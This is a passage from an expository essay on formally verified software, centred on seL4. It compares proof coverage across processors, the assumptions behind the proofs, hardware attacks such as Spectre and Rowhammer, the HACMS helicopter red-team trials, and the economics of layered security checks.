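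The security theorems took far less work. The integrity proof took less than ten person-months. The confidentiality proof had taken just under fourteen when Heiser and colleagues described it, with 13 of its more than 1,250 lemmas (intermediate results) still to prove. They estimate that reasoning about the specification instead of the code reduces the effort about tenfold. Proving functional correctness thus takes a large, fixed amount of work, and someone who wants only one narrow security property has to decide whether that work is worthwhile.

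Larger kernels would cost disproportionately more. Heiser reports that effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, so doubling the size quadruples the work. In the best case, dividing a system into *k* independent modules of equal size reduces the total from *n*² to

*k* × (*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*.

However, this saving is hard to get inside a microkernel, because its few functions depend heavily on one another. Heiser thinks only a component that many systems can reuse justifies the expense.

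Changes also take a lot of proof work. The largest addition to seL4 so far is the MCS configuration, for "mixed-criticality systems" in which safety-critical tasks share a processor with less important ones. It can limit a network driver to two of every ten microseconds, for example, so that a car's control software always finishes on time. Heiser (2022), in *The seL4 Report*, gives January 2022 as the date of the proof connecting the MCS specification to its design. The proof for the C code followed four and a half years later. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (seL4 Foundation, 2026) reports that the MCS proofs also uncovered a number of the issues fixed in that version.

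### Which processors have which theorems

The theorems proved about seL4 differ between processors, though people often call it "verified" without saying which version they mean. Proofcraft finished two important proofs in 2026. On 29 June it announced functional correctness for the MCS configuration on RISC-V, an open processor architecture. On 21 August it announced confidentiality for AArch64, the 64-bit version of the widely used Arm architecture.

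| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arm, 32-bit, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No | No |
| Arm, 64-bit (AArch64) | Yes | Yes | Yes (August 2026) | No |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (2021) |
| RISC-V, 64-bit, MCS | Yes (June 2026) | No | No | No |
| x86, 64-bit | Yes | No | No | No |

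Hypervisor mode lets the kernel host whole guest operating systems, and x86 is the architecture of most desktop computers. Heiser (2021) announced the binary proof for RISC-V in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists binary correctness only for one 32-bit Arm board. Anyone who needs the binary proof on RISC-V should check that it covers the version they plan to use.

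The security theorems for AArch64 cover the C code but not the compiled binary, so developers still have to trust GCC to compile it correctly. By the strict position's standard, a developer who builds on a 64-bit Arm chip does not have an end-to-end proof. The 32-bit Arm version comes much closer, but its start-up code and a small amount of assembly are still unverified.

All of these proofs also assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core. Proofcraft is working on a setup in which each core runs its own copy of seL4, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that project to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

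### Why the layers belong in one theorem

Separate proofs of the application, driver, compiler and processor may not give the same assurance as an end-to-end proof, because the people who write them may make different assumptions about the interfaces between the parts. Loow, Kumar and colleagues (2019) observed that researchers had verified realistic compilers and realistic processors, but the results had not been compatible enough to combine into one theorem about running such a compiler on such a processor.

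In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) joined the layers of a small controller that switches a lightbulb on and off in response to network commands. Their theorem covers the application, the device drivers, the compiler and a RISC-V processor. According to an abstract from PLDI, a programming languages conference, the group began with a commercial microcontroller and ordinary compiled C code. They then replaced the hardware and software one piece at a time with versions written in the proof assistant Coq, showing that each new piece worked with the conventional ones before joining all the proofs.

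A hypothetical mistake in such a device shows what the joining adds. An Ethernet packet ends with a four-byte checksum. Suppose the driver's engineers prove that it reports the total number of bytes received, including the checksum, while the application's engineers assume that the number covers only the content. Both proofs are valid, but the application will treat four bytes of checksum as part of a command. If *E* stands for the behaviour of the network card and *P* for the property that the bulb obeys only proper commands, the two teams have proved

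*E* ⇒ *G* (the driver) and *A* ⇒ *P* (the application),

where *G* is what the driver guarantees and *A* is what the application assumes. Getting from *E* to *P* requires a proof that *G* ⇒ *A*, and here it is false. When the two proofs are separate documents, perhaps in different tools, nobody has to prove that step. In a single theorem, the proof checker won't accept the result without it.

Joining the proofs also shortens the list of things a reader has to trust. Let *M* be the description of the processor's instructions, which the hardware has to satisfy and on which the software relies. The joined proof establishes

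B(hardware running the program) ⊆ *M*-behaviours of the program ⊆ B(specification).

The left-hand proof fails if *M* specifies something the hardware doesn't do, and the right-hand proof fails if *M* specifies too little for the software to work. A reader checking whether the device is correct can therefore ignore *M* and read only the two ends. With separate proofs, *M* and every other such description between the application and the chip would be part of the trusted base.

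The same approach works for cryptography. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (2024), Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues verified a small server that flips one stored bit when it receives a properly authenticated message. The theorem's statement involves only machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic curves, so OpenSSL's flawed shortcut could not have passed such a proof. The group used techniques ranging from computer algebra to hand-guided proof, but justified all of them inside Coq, so a reader need not trust the individual tools. The seL4 chain is less unified, because the link between C and the binary relies on separate solvers. However, people build products on seL4, while the MIT group's examples control a lightbulb and a single bit.

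In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (October 2026), Kaashoek and Zeldovich applied the idea to a complete, though small, operating system. With extensive help from AI agents, they verified xv6, a kernel that MIT uses for teaching. They proved theorems about the compiled kernel file rather than its C source code, using a machine model that includes the official formal description of RISC-V.

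Starting a new program in xv6 involves an interface that is easy to get wrong. The kernel writes the program's instructions into memory, but a RISC-V processor may keep running old instructions from its cache until the kernel executes a special instruction, fence.i. If the proof modeled memory as a single simple store, a kernel that omitted fence.i would pass the proof but sometimes run the wrong program on real hardware. The xv6 model lets a core fetch outdated instructions, so the proof succeeds only if the kernel uses fence.i correctly.

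Kaashoek and Zeldovich found eleven bugs in xv6, some of which would crash the kernel, and one in the official description of RISC-V. Their proof covers start-up code, assembly code and eight cores running at once, all of which the seL4 proofs leave out. But it doesn't cover confidentiality, so a version of xv6 that let one process read another's secrets could still satisfy their theorem.

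## The objection that attackers will turn to the proof's assumptions

If Kaashoek and Zeldovich had modelled memory as a single simple store, their proof would have held for a kernel that sometimes ran the wrong program. Critics of the strict position think that every formal model has gaps like this, and that an attacker who cannot get past the proved code will look for them.

Some of these critics build verified software themselves. Toby Murray was the first author of the paper on seL4's confidentiality proof. Five years later, Murray and van Oorschot reported in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (2018) that Google listed more than 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" and "bug free". A page explaining why the proofs do not guarantee that seL4 is unhackable or bug free appeared near the top of a search for seL4's proofs.

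### A proof is about a model

Murray and van Oorschot distinguish deductive statements, which follow from axioms by logic and concern abstractions, from inductive ones, which rest on observation and concern the world. A theorem that a program leaks nothing is deductive, while the claim that a particular computer leaks nothing when running the program is inductive. Even a valid proof, which no observation can refute, cannot by itself establish the claim about the computer.

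Herley and van Oorschot had already applied this distinction to security research in general in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017). They see "no possibility whatsoever" of proving rigorously that a real system is invulnerable to all attacks, in a passage quoted in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024).

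The notation for refinement shows where the difficulty lies:

B(real machine) ⊆ B(model of the machine) ⊆ B(specification).

A complete proof establishes that the model of the system meets its specification. The claim that the machine behaves as the model describes is about silicon and electricity, and engineers can support it only with evidence. If the machine does something the model forbids, the system may violate its specification even though every step of the proof is correct. Even if both claims are true, an attacker may succeed by observing something the model leaves out, such as timing.

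How much this matters depends on what "secure" means. Murray and van Oorschot give three definitions:

1. The system withstands the attacks that people actually carry out over a fixed period.
2. The system withstands every possible attack.
3. The system withstands every attack open to an attacker with specified powers of computation and observation.

A proof can show only that a system is secure against the attacks covered by its model, and the result applies to a real system only if the machine and the attacker fit that model. Many people who hear "proved secure" assume the system is secure against every possible attack, which no method can show because nobody can list every power an attacker might have. A system may also be called secure because nobody has broken it so far, but that is equally true of an unproved program that nobody bothers to attack. Böhme therefore warns that a system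 may appear secure only until someone has a reason to break it.

### What seL4's proofs assume

The seL4 developers publish the assumptions behind their theorems. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* has seven main items:

- The kernel's assembly code is correct. It comes to about 340 lines on Arm, and handles entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware.
- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it is running within its operating conditions.
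- The assembly code correctly manages the caches and the store of recent address translations, so that neither affects what the kernel does.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code bring the kernel into a consistent initial state.
- The developers have identified every condition needed to stop address translation from disturbing the kernel's own use of memory. They proved that the kernel meets the conditions on their list, but the proof checker does not force that list to be complete.
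- No device misuses direct memory access (DMA), which lets hardware such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. A bad driver could make such a card overwrite the kernel, so these drivers need proofs too.
- The hardware model captures every channel through which information can leak. The developers know that this is false. The assumption matters only for confidentiality, and because of it that theorem does not cover timing.

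The developers also assume that their logic is consistent and that Isabelle/HOL checked the proof correctly, but they think the seven items above are much more likely to cause trouble.

More proof could remove some of these assumptions, as the xv6 proof did for start-up code and assembly. But no proof about software can remove the assumption that the hardware works, which is one line on the list but covers everything that a processor and its memory chips might do.

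Some assumptions are also hard to see. Murray and van Oorschot examined a model of Arm's instruction set that runs to about 7,000 lines. Arm's manual says that certain results are "UNKNOWN" and may change from moment to moment, but the model represents them all by one fixed, unspecified value. With this model, one could almost certainly prove that an instruction always returns the same unknown value, which real chips need not do. They think the discrepancy is probably harmless for the isolation proofs that used this model. Whether a model is accurate enough depends on the property being proved.

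### Theorems that state the wrong thing

The specification can also be flawed. In *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, Jaeger and Hardin (2009) consider a malicious developer who wants to deliver a trap together with a valid proof. A contradictory specification would be ideal for this, because any claim can be proved from a contradiction. They wrote one that requires a number to equal both 0 and 1, and note that most tools for the B method, a system for developing software by refinement, would report it as fully proved.

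An end-to-end proof rules out this trick, because no program can satisfy a contradictory specification and the developer would get stuck writing the code. But it doesn't protect against a specification that requires too little. Böhme's example is an Android tool for cropping images, released in 2018, that marked the unwanted part as cropped but left the data in the file. People who shared a cropped picture of a credit card could have shared the number as well, and researchers noticed the flaw only five years later. A specification that described only the visible picture would have allowed the flaw.

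The main defence is to read the theorem carefully, which takes time. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that it had taken about a person-week to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

### Spectre

Murray and van Oorschot illustrate the gap between model and machine with a correct bounds check:

if *i* < *N*, then set *r* to *a*[*i*].

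The array *a* has *N* elements, so the program never puts anything from outside the array into *r*. But a processor may have to wait hundreds of cycles for *N* to arrive from main memory. To save time, it predicts the result of the comparison from earlier results and carries on. An attacker can send many valid values of *i*, so that the processor predicts the comparison will succeed, and then send one far beyond the end of the array. The processor reads *a*[*i*] early, and when *N* arrives and the comparison fails, it discards the result. However, it does not remove the line of memory that the read brought into the cache.

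To learn the contents of the forbidden location, the attacker needs code that uses the fetched byte *v* to choose a second address to read, such as *b*[4096 × *v*]. The attacker then times a read of *b*[4096 × *k*] for each *k* from 0 to 255. The read is fast when *k* = *v*, because that line is already in the cache.

An engineer could model this program and the cache, and prove that the program affects only the parts of the cache belonging to *i*, *r* and *a*. The proof would be valid, but researchers showed when they published Spectre in January 2018 that the corresponding claim about many real processors is false. Adding speculative execution to the model would deal with Spectre, but Murray and van Oorschot note that some other exotic feature might require another change the following year.

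Böhme counts Spectre as a violation of seL4's confidentiality guarantee. That fairly describes what users might have expected, but the theorem never covered timing. Spectre added a way to extract secrets through correct code that did not need to access them.

### Rowhammer

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in tightly packed rows. Repeatedly accessing one row can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows enough to flip some of their bits. A program can thus change memory it has no permission to write, while accessing only its own. Murray and van Oorschot point out that formal models usually assume a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. On seL4, a single flipped bit in a stored capability might turn read permission into write permission.

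Manufacturers built a defence against bit flips into DDR4 memory chips, but *Exploiting Hardware from Software* (2023), a doctoral thesis, reports that attackers can still flip bits on millions of devices previously thought safe. It also describes new exploits that get around hardware defences against Spectre.

Spectre breaks only the confidentiality theorem. The processor discards its mistaken work, so the program's results remain correct and the theorems about functional correctness and integrity still hold. Rowhammer changes the contents of memory, after which none of the theorems is guaranteed to hold. The maker of a brake controller that holds no secrets could reasonably ignore Spectre but not Rowhammer.

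### Attacks on two proved architectures

In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) looked for such gaps in two security designs for small, cheap processors. Sancus_V runs trusted code in an enclave, a protected region meant to stay safe even if an attacker controls all the other software. VRASED lets someone check remotely what software a device holds. The designers of both had published security proofs, and Van Bulck and Piessens had co-written the one for Sancus_V.

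Bognar and colleagues searched for behaviour that would invalidate the proofs' assumptions, then wrote attacks and ran them on cycle-by-cycle simulations of the hardware designs. They found many attacks, all of which broke properties the designers had proved. The causes were mismatches between model and implementation, attacker capabilities missing from the model, and errors in the reasoning. Some attacks exploited simple programming errors, and one used a new side channel through DMA.

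The Sancus_V theorem concerns interrupts. Let *T*(*s*) be a trusted program with a secret *s*, let *A* be an attacker who can start the program and time it, and let *A′* be one who can also interrupt it at a chosen moment. Writing ≡ for "the attacker sees no difference", the theorem implies:

if *A*[*T*(0)] ≡ *A*[*T*(1)], then *A′*[*T*(0)] ≡ *A′*[*T*(1)].

In other words, a program that is safe without interrupts is safe with them, so its programmer can ignore them. Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, list seven mismatches that Bognar and colleagues had found between the model and the processor:

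| In the model | In the processor |
|---|---|
| No instruction takes more than six cycles | One takes seven |
| The first instruction after an interrupt takes its usual time | It takes one extra cycle |
| An attacker can resume an interrupted enclave only once | The attacker can do so repeatedly |
| An interrupt handler cannot restart the enclave | It can |
| There is only one enclave | An attacker can create several |
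| Enclave code cannot access unprotected memory | It can |
| Enclave code cannot change how interrupts behave | It can |

A processor finishes its current instruction before it handles an interrupt, so the delay can reveal which instruction was running. Sancus_V hides this by padding the delay to a constant six cycles. Roughly, if the instruction has *w* cycles left, the processor waits a further 6 − *w*. The padding fails for the seven-cycle instruction because *w* can be seven, and padding cannot shorten a delay.

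Access to unprotected memory allows a different attack. Suppose a secret bit selects one of two branches. One writes 42 to public memory and then idles for a cycle, while the other idles first and then writes 42. Both branches take the same time and leave the same result, but an attacker who schedules an interrupt after the first cycle can see whether 42 has been written yet.

The Sancus_V proof was a pen-and-paper argument about a model, and nobody had proved that the hardware design matched that model. By the strict position's standard, it was only a partial check. An attempt to prove that the hardware refined the model would have failed at the seven-cycle instruction. The seven mismatches therefore support the demand for end-to-end proof at least as much as they count against it. The missing attacker capabilities are better evidence for the critics, because a proof that extends to the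 hardware can still omit something the attacker can do.

### Repairs that opened new leaks

Busi and colleagues built ALVIE, a tool that runs many short programs on a simulated Sancus processor, constructs a model of the processor's behaviour from the results, and searches that model for leaks. It confirmed the repairs for six of the seven mismatches but could not test the seventh because it could not yet create several enclaves. When ALVIE finds no leak, users can be at least 96% confident that the chance of a mistaken verdict is under 4%, for the kinds of program and attacker they specified.

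ALVIE also found two new leaks in the repaired processor. One arose because the processor now blocked an enclave's access to unprotected memory by resetting itself. If the two branches attempt the access at different times, a well-timed interrupt arrives before the reset in one branch and never arrives in the other, which again reveals the secret. The obvious repair was to follow the model, in which a forbidden access transfers control to an exception handler.

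Busi, Degano and colleagues then found, in *Exceptions Prove the Rule* (2024), that the model leaked as well. In their example, one branch idles for two cycles and then attempts a forbidden write that takes four, while the other immediately attempts one that takes six. Without interrupts, the attacker sees an exception after six cycles either way. If the attacker times an interrupt to arrive just after the branch, the interrupt handler runs first in one case and the exception handler in the other.

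So the theorem was false, and the published proof contained an error that a proof checker would have caught. The proposed repair starts the exception handler a fixed six cycles after the forbidden instruction begins. The exceptions then arrive after eight cycles in one branch and six in the other, so even an attacker without interrupts can tell the branches apart. The program still leaks, but it no longer satisfies the theorem's "if" clause, and the programmer becomes responsible for avoiding the leak.

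### Klein's reply

Klein answered the general objection in a 2009 article about the seL4 proof, which Murray and van Oorschot quote. Klein agreed that attackers would have to look at the assumptions, and saw this as the benefit. The proof serves to "take 7,500 lines of C code out of the equation", leaving much less for people to examine. The unproved part, which is the start-up and assembly code on seL4's list, comes to about 1,540 of 9,040 lines, or roughly a sixth. Herley and van Oorschot accept the point, and say a formal guarantee is valuable because it concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions.

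Other methods rest on assumptions too. Murray and van Oorschot observe that fuzzing gives assurance only if the program in use never reaches a state that the fuzzer did not visit, which they consider vanishingly unlikely for any substantial program. Tests also depend on the hardware, and Spectre and Rowhammer threaten unverified software at least as much as verified software.

The weakness of Klein's reply is that the list may be short because it is vague. When Murray and colleagues finished seL4's information-flow proof in November 2012, they warned that the proof could hold even if the kernel failed to clear some processor register that it never read. Within a month, Anna Lyons found a leak of this sort on the type of Arm processor for which they had verified seL4. The processor has a small monitor that helps programs coordinate their access to memory. The kernel did not clear it when switching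 between threads, so one thread could conceivably use it to signal to another. The proof's model omitted the monitor because the kernel never used it.

### Extending the model

The seL4 group fixed the problem with the monitor and also proved confidentiality properties over a detailed model of Arm's instruction set, to check whether the kernel needed to clear any other state of this kind. They later connected the result to their model of the kernel. The discovery thus led them to check everything in the instruction-set model, whereas an ordinary patch would have fixed only the monitor.

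Böhme wants attacking the real system after a proof succeeds to become standard practice. If an attack works, the engineers should find the assumption, property or proof tool at fault, correct it so that the formal description shows the attack, repair the software and prove it again. The procedure ends when nobody can find another attack, which by Anderson's 1972 reasoning leaves the system's security unknown. It resembles the treadmill that Schell described, though each round can remove a whole class of attack. Böhme thinks any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws, but still ranks seL4 among the most secure systems ever built.

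Timing is the hardest test of this approach, and designers have often left it out deliberately. In *Wait a Cycle*, Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck (2025) note that security analyses of small trusted environments, some with formally verified cryptography, commonly dismiss side channels because they assume simple processors are less prone to them. For larger processors, Böhme doubts that anyone can list every optimisation whose timing might depend on a secret. For example, a rule against speculating on secret-dependent branches would address Spectre, but other optimisations would need their own rules.

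Heiser's group has proposed a more general remedy called time protection. The kernel divides large shared caches between domains, so that one domain's activity cannot evict another's data. It resets smaller components, such as the branch predictor, whenever it switches domains. The time a reset takes can vary, so the kernel waits until a fixed moment before starting the next domain. A proof would have to show that the kernel divides or resets every component in the model and that the switch always ends on schedule, but it would not have to calculate how long anything takes.

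Time protection still depends on a complete list of the components that programs share, and on hardware that lets the kernel divide or reset each one. It does not prevent leaks between programs in the same domain. As of 2026, seL4's theorems do not cover it, and their published assumptions still exclude timing channels.

### Whether the objection refutes necessity or sufficiency

The objection refutes the claim that a complete proof suffices against every possible attack. Careful supporters of proof do not make that claim, but the strict position needs something close to it if "suffices" means that the owner of a real machine can stop worrying. A proof suffices in the third sense of security, against an attacker with specified powers, provided that the machine matches the model, which it did not in the cases of Spectre and Rowhammer.

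The objection does not show that end-to-end proof is unnecessary. An attacker who can exploit the hardware would just as readily exploit a missing comparison in the code, and leaving the code unproved does not fix the hardware. The owner of a proved system, unlike the owner of an unproved one, also knows that any successful attack on the proved properties must violate one of the proof's assumptions.

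The objection does change how much a proof helps in a given setting. If the easiest attack through the code takes effort *c* and the easiest through the assumptions takes effort *h*, an attacker needs only the smaller of the two. A complete proof rules out attacks through the code, so it raises the effort needed by *h* − *c* when *c* is smaller, and by nothing otherwise. On a server that runs strangers' programs, those programs can time the caches and flip bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, so *h* may be low. A device that only exchanges network messages with strangers gives them far less access to its hardware, so a proof of its software is likely to help much more.

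## The view that layered partial assurance is enough

Raising the effort an attack requires from *c* to *h* stops only attackers willing to expend *c* but not *h*. Building on this point, supporters of layered checking hold that a system is secure enough when attacking it takes more effort than it is worth to the attacker, and that the system's owner should reach that level as cheaply as possible.

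Suppose an attack costs *C* to prepare and succeeds with probability *p*, and success is worth *V* to the attacker. An attacker who wants a profit will go ahead only if

*pV* > *C*.

The condition does not require *p* to be zero. A proof lowers *p*, but so do cheaper measures. An owner can also lower *V*, for example by keeping less money on any one machine.

zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, a 2026 essay from a firm that audits cryptographic code, puts the case in terms of the attacker's return on investment. It recommends eight layers, which include fuzzing, AI tools, human audits, formal verification, rewards for outsiders who report bugs, and monitoring. Cheap methods should run all the time, and only the most critical properties should get the strongest guarantees. The firm rejects the demand to verify an entire codebase. It also sells several of the layers.

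Figures from one aircraft illustrate the money argument. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that one of the two computers on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, originally had 87,000 lines of C++. The seL4 group spent about twelve person-years proving 8,500 lines of code correct. At the same rate, the helicopter code would take over 120 person-years. If effort grows with the square of code size, as Heiser reports, it would take more than 1,200.

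Partial checks take far less effort per line of code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives the example of Infer, a static analyser that Facebook runs on every change its programmers submit. Infer checks most changes in under ten minutes, and programmers must address the problems it reports before their code is merged. To run this quickly, it looks for only two kinds of error, null pointers and resource leaks.

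Those who demand complete proof can reply that attackers pay *C* once and can then reuse the attack, so with *m* targets the condition becomes *mpV* > *C*. In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over its mobile connection while a reporter was driving it on a highway, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. If a similar attack cost a million dollars to develop and worked on all of them, it would break even at 71 cents per car, and a hostile state may not need a profit. Fisher and colleagues also describe "exploit kits", which let people with little skill reuse other people's attacks.

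Estimates of *C* also go out of date. zkSecurity thinks that some advanced cryptographic systems long had an "accidental shelter" because few attackers understood them and simpler targets held more money. In 2026, as AI tools made unfamiliar code easier to study, people exploited two such systems in live use for the first time. A proof does not depend on an estimate of what attackers will spend, but it might not have helped here. Both systems failed because nobody had correctly finished a set-up procedure that audits usually leave out.

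### How layers multiply

If an attack has to get past several barriers, and it gets past barrier *i* with probability *qᵢ* whatever happens at the others, it gets past all of them with probability

*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*.

Four mediocre barriers that each stop 90% of attacks will together let through 0.1⁴, or one attack in 10,000, while a single excellent barrier that stops 99% will let through one in 100. This comparison is the best argument for buying several cheap layers instead of one expensive one.

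The product is correct only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system contains one flaw that defeats all four at once, such as a flaw in the kernel on which they all run. The chance of a successful attack is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 1.01%,

about a hundred times higher than before. A fifth barrier of the same kind would reduce it only from 1.010% to 1.001%.

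Differences in attackers' skill weaken layered protection even more. Suppose nine attackers in ten get past each barrier 1% of the time, and the tenth is an expert who gets past each one 91% of the time. Each barrier still stops 90% of attacks on average, since the fraction that gets through is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1. But the expert gets past all four with probability 0.91⁴, or 69%, so about 6.9% of all attacks succeed. An engineer who measured each barrier separately and multiplied the results would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly 700.

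Checks before release have the same weakness, because a flaw that is hard for one method to find is often hard for others. Heartbleed escaped several kinds of check, partly because it rarely caused a crash or disturbed normal use.

Proponents of the strict position conclude from this that the layers protect least against the attackers who matter most. Supporters of layering can answer that, by the same arithmetic, a proof is most useful at a point such as the kernel, where one flaw would defeat every other barrier.

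### Rebuilding a helicopter on seL4

The US defence research agency DARPA tried this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS. The attackers in its adversary model knew the complete design and all the source code but had no physical access to the vehicle. Researchers assumed the hardware was correct. Cofer and colleagues, who did much of the work, also excluded radio jamming and attackers who had stolen an authorised user's identity.

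DARPA hired a "red team" of professional attackers and gave them six weeks with each original vehicle, including its documentation and source code. They found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves. They broke into the Little Bird helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory faults in other companies' components. Klein, Andronick and colleagues write in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

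The researchers started with the quadcopter. DARPA's *HACMS* relates that they rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language whose programs are memory-safe by construction. They then proved three properties of the whole vehicle:

- It is memory-safe.
- It discards every message that is malformed or does not come from an authorised sender.
- It eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it.

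None of this establishes functional correctness, and this version did not use seL4. Even so, the red team could not break in remotely after another six weeks of trying, again with the source code.

In the next phase, the researchers assumed that one layer had already failed. They gave the quadcopter a second computer, as on the Little Bird. A flight computer kept the vehicle in the air, and a mission computer communicated with the ground and handled the camera. On the mission computer, seL4 separated the trusted software from an ordinary copy of Linux that ran the camera and WiFi software. The red team received full administrator rights inside Linux. They destroyed the camera software, once while the quadcopter was flying, but could not break out of Linux or disturb the flight.

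Boeing's engineers, most of whom were not specialists in proof, rebuilt the Little Bird in a similar way. In the method Klein and colleagues describe, engineers first run all the old mission software in one virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. This adds no security, but it lets them divide the software among several virtual machines with narrow channels between them. They then rewrite the most important parts to run directly on seL4 and leave the rest in Linux.

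The design limits what an attacker gains by taking over any one component. In the quadcopter, only the cryptography component can send messages to the driver for the flight computer's link, and no other component can read its keys. On the Little Bird, an attacker who took over the network software could alter or insert packets, but the encryption would make the tampering detectable. An attacker who took over the camera could send false data to the mission software, so the mission software has to check what it receives.

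In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard, while the red team attacked it from inside. The team injected a virus through a maintenance device plugged into a USB socket, and used malicious camera software to try to send the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Neither attack affected the safety of the flight, and the pilot did not touch the controls.

The support for each part of these vehicles varied a great deal, as Klein and colleagues and Cofer and colleagues report:

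| Part | Grounds for trusting it |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | Machine-checked proofs |
| Software that keeps the helicopter inside a set area | Proof of functional correctness |
| Program that sets up components at start-up | Proof about a precise model, not the code |
| Communication code between components | Proof for one type of connection |
| Cryptography and mission software | Memory-safe language |
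| Network software | Careful programming in ordinary C |
| Tool that assembled the system | Mostly unverified |
| Operating system of the helicopter's flight computer | Commercial product, shielded by the mission computer |
| Linux, camera and WiFi | None, but confined by seL4 |

DARPA's statement that the intruders were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition goes beyond what the theorems established. The quadcopter's mission computer ran Linux on seL4 in hypervisor mode. Klein and colleagues report a proof of functional correctness for that mode, but not of integrity or confidentiality. They also say that the link between the kernel's theorems and the security of the whole vehicle was informal.

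They nonetheless claim that the approach makes a system highly robust "even without formal proof of its overall security". By the strict position's standard, the vehicles were only partly checked, so their resistance is evidence that such a system can withstand a capable attacker. The first quadcopter is even stronger evidence for layering, because it resisted attack with a memory-safe language and authenticated messages but without a proved kernel.

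The tests inside Linux give more support to proof. Klein and colleagues write that their whole argument depends on the running system enforcing the boundaries between components. One flaw in the kernel could have broken all those boundaries at once, like the common flaw in the arithmetic above. HACMS therefore best supports an intermediate position: proof for the part that everything else depends on, and cheaper methods elsewhere. Klein and colleagues would go further, and consider a theorem about the whole system feasible.

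The evidence is limited on either reading. The red team found no memory or isolation failures in the verified components, and its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, describes the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack". Failed attacks are weak evidence of security, though DARPA says that attackers also failed in a later public challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON. The programme also changed the language, encryption, architecture and kernel together. Nobody attacked a helicopter with the same architecture on a well-tested but unproved kernel, so the results do not show how much the proof contributed.

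### Sparse flaws and dense flaws

Layers of checking before release work best if each flaw removed brings the program noticeably closer to having none. In 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether flaws are sparse or dense. Dan Geer took up the question that year in a Black Hat security conference talk, which Kill Screen reproduces. Removing one flaw is a real improvement if there are six, but makes no detectable difference if there are six thousand. Geer believed that flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all. It would offer ten times any competing bid and publish everything it bought, making other countries' stockpiles worthless.

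Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but unevenly spread, so removing the easy ones still helped a lot. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) proposes that flaws are sparse in heavily studied programs such as OpenSSL, but that the world's code as a whole is so large and changes so fast that new flaws appear faster than old ones are fixed. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) takes the most pessimistic view, that any modern software in use always has more flaws to find.

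In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used a US government index of known vulnerabilities to test whether flaws run out as people find them. If they do, people should find fewer in a given release as it ages. Rescorla counted discoveries over time in one release each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, and found no significant decline in any. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for those from 1999.

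Rescorla then made the most favourable assumptions for bug-finding, pooled all 1,391 usable flaws and fitted a curve in which the rate of discovery falls as e^(−*t*/*θ*). The best fit had *θ* = 48.6 months. Half of the flaws would then remain after

48.6 × ln 2 ≈ 34 months,

and someone would find any given flaw within a year with probability 1 − e^(−12/48.6), or about 22%. Rescorla considered this an overestimate, because recent programs could not yet have any old flaws to discover, which made the decline look steeper than it was. The data could not rule out that the supply was not shrinking at all.

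But the records were poor, and Rescorla could not measure how hard people were looking. If more people search a program as it becomes popular, they may keep finding flaws at a steady rate even while the supply shrinks. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* did find a shrinking supply in the operating system OpenBSD. A later study with more data confirmed the decline but found that it started later and was slower than Ozment had predicted.

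Rediscovery rates offer another way to estimate the supply of flaws. If a program has *N* flaws, all equally easy to find, and defenders find *D* of them in a year, they should find a fraction *D*/*N* of any attacker's secret collection. If defenders find 100 flaws, including 5.7% of the attacker's, *N* is about 1,750. If they find 12.7% of the attacker's, *N* is about 790.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examines more than 200 attacks that a private group built between 2002 and 2016 on flaws that had no fix. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile. CyberScoop reports that the figure was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after fourteen years. The average attack remained usable for 6.9 years, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half. After finding a flaw, the group typically took 22 days to build a working attack.

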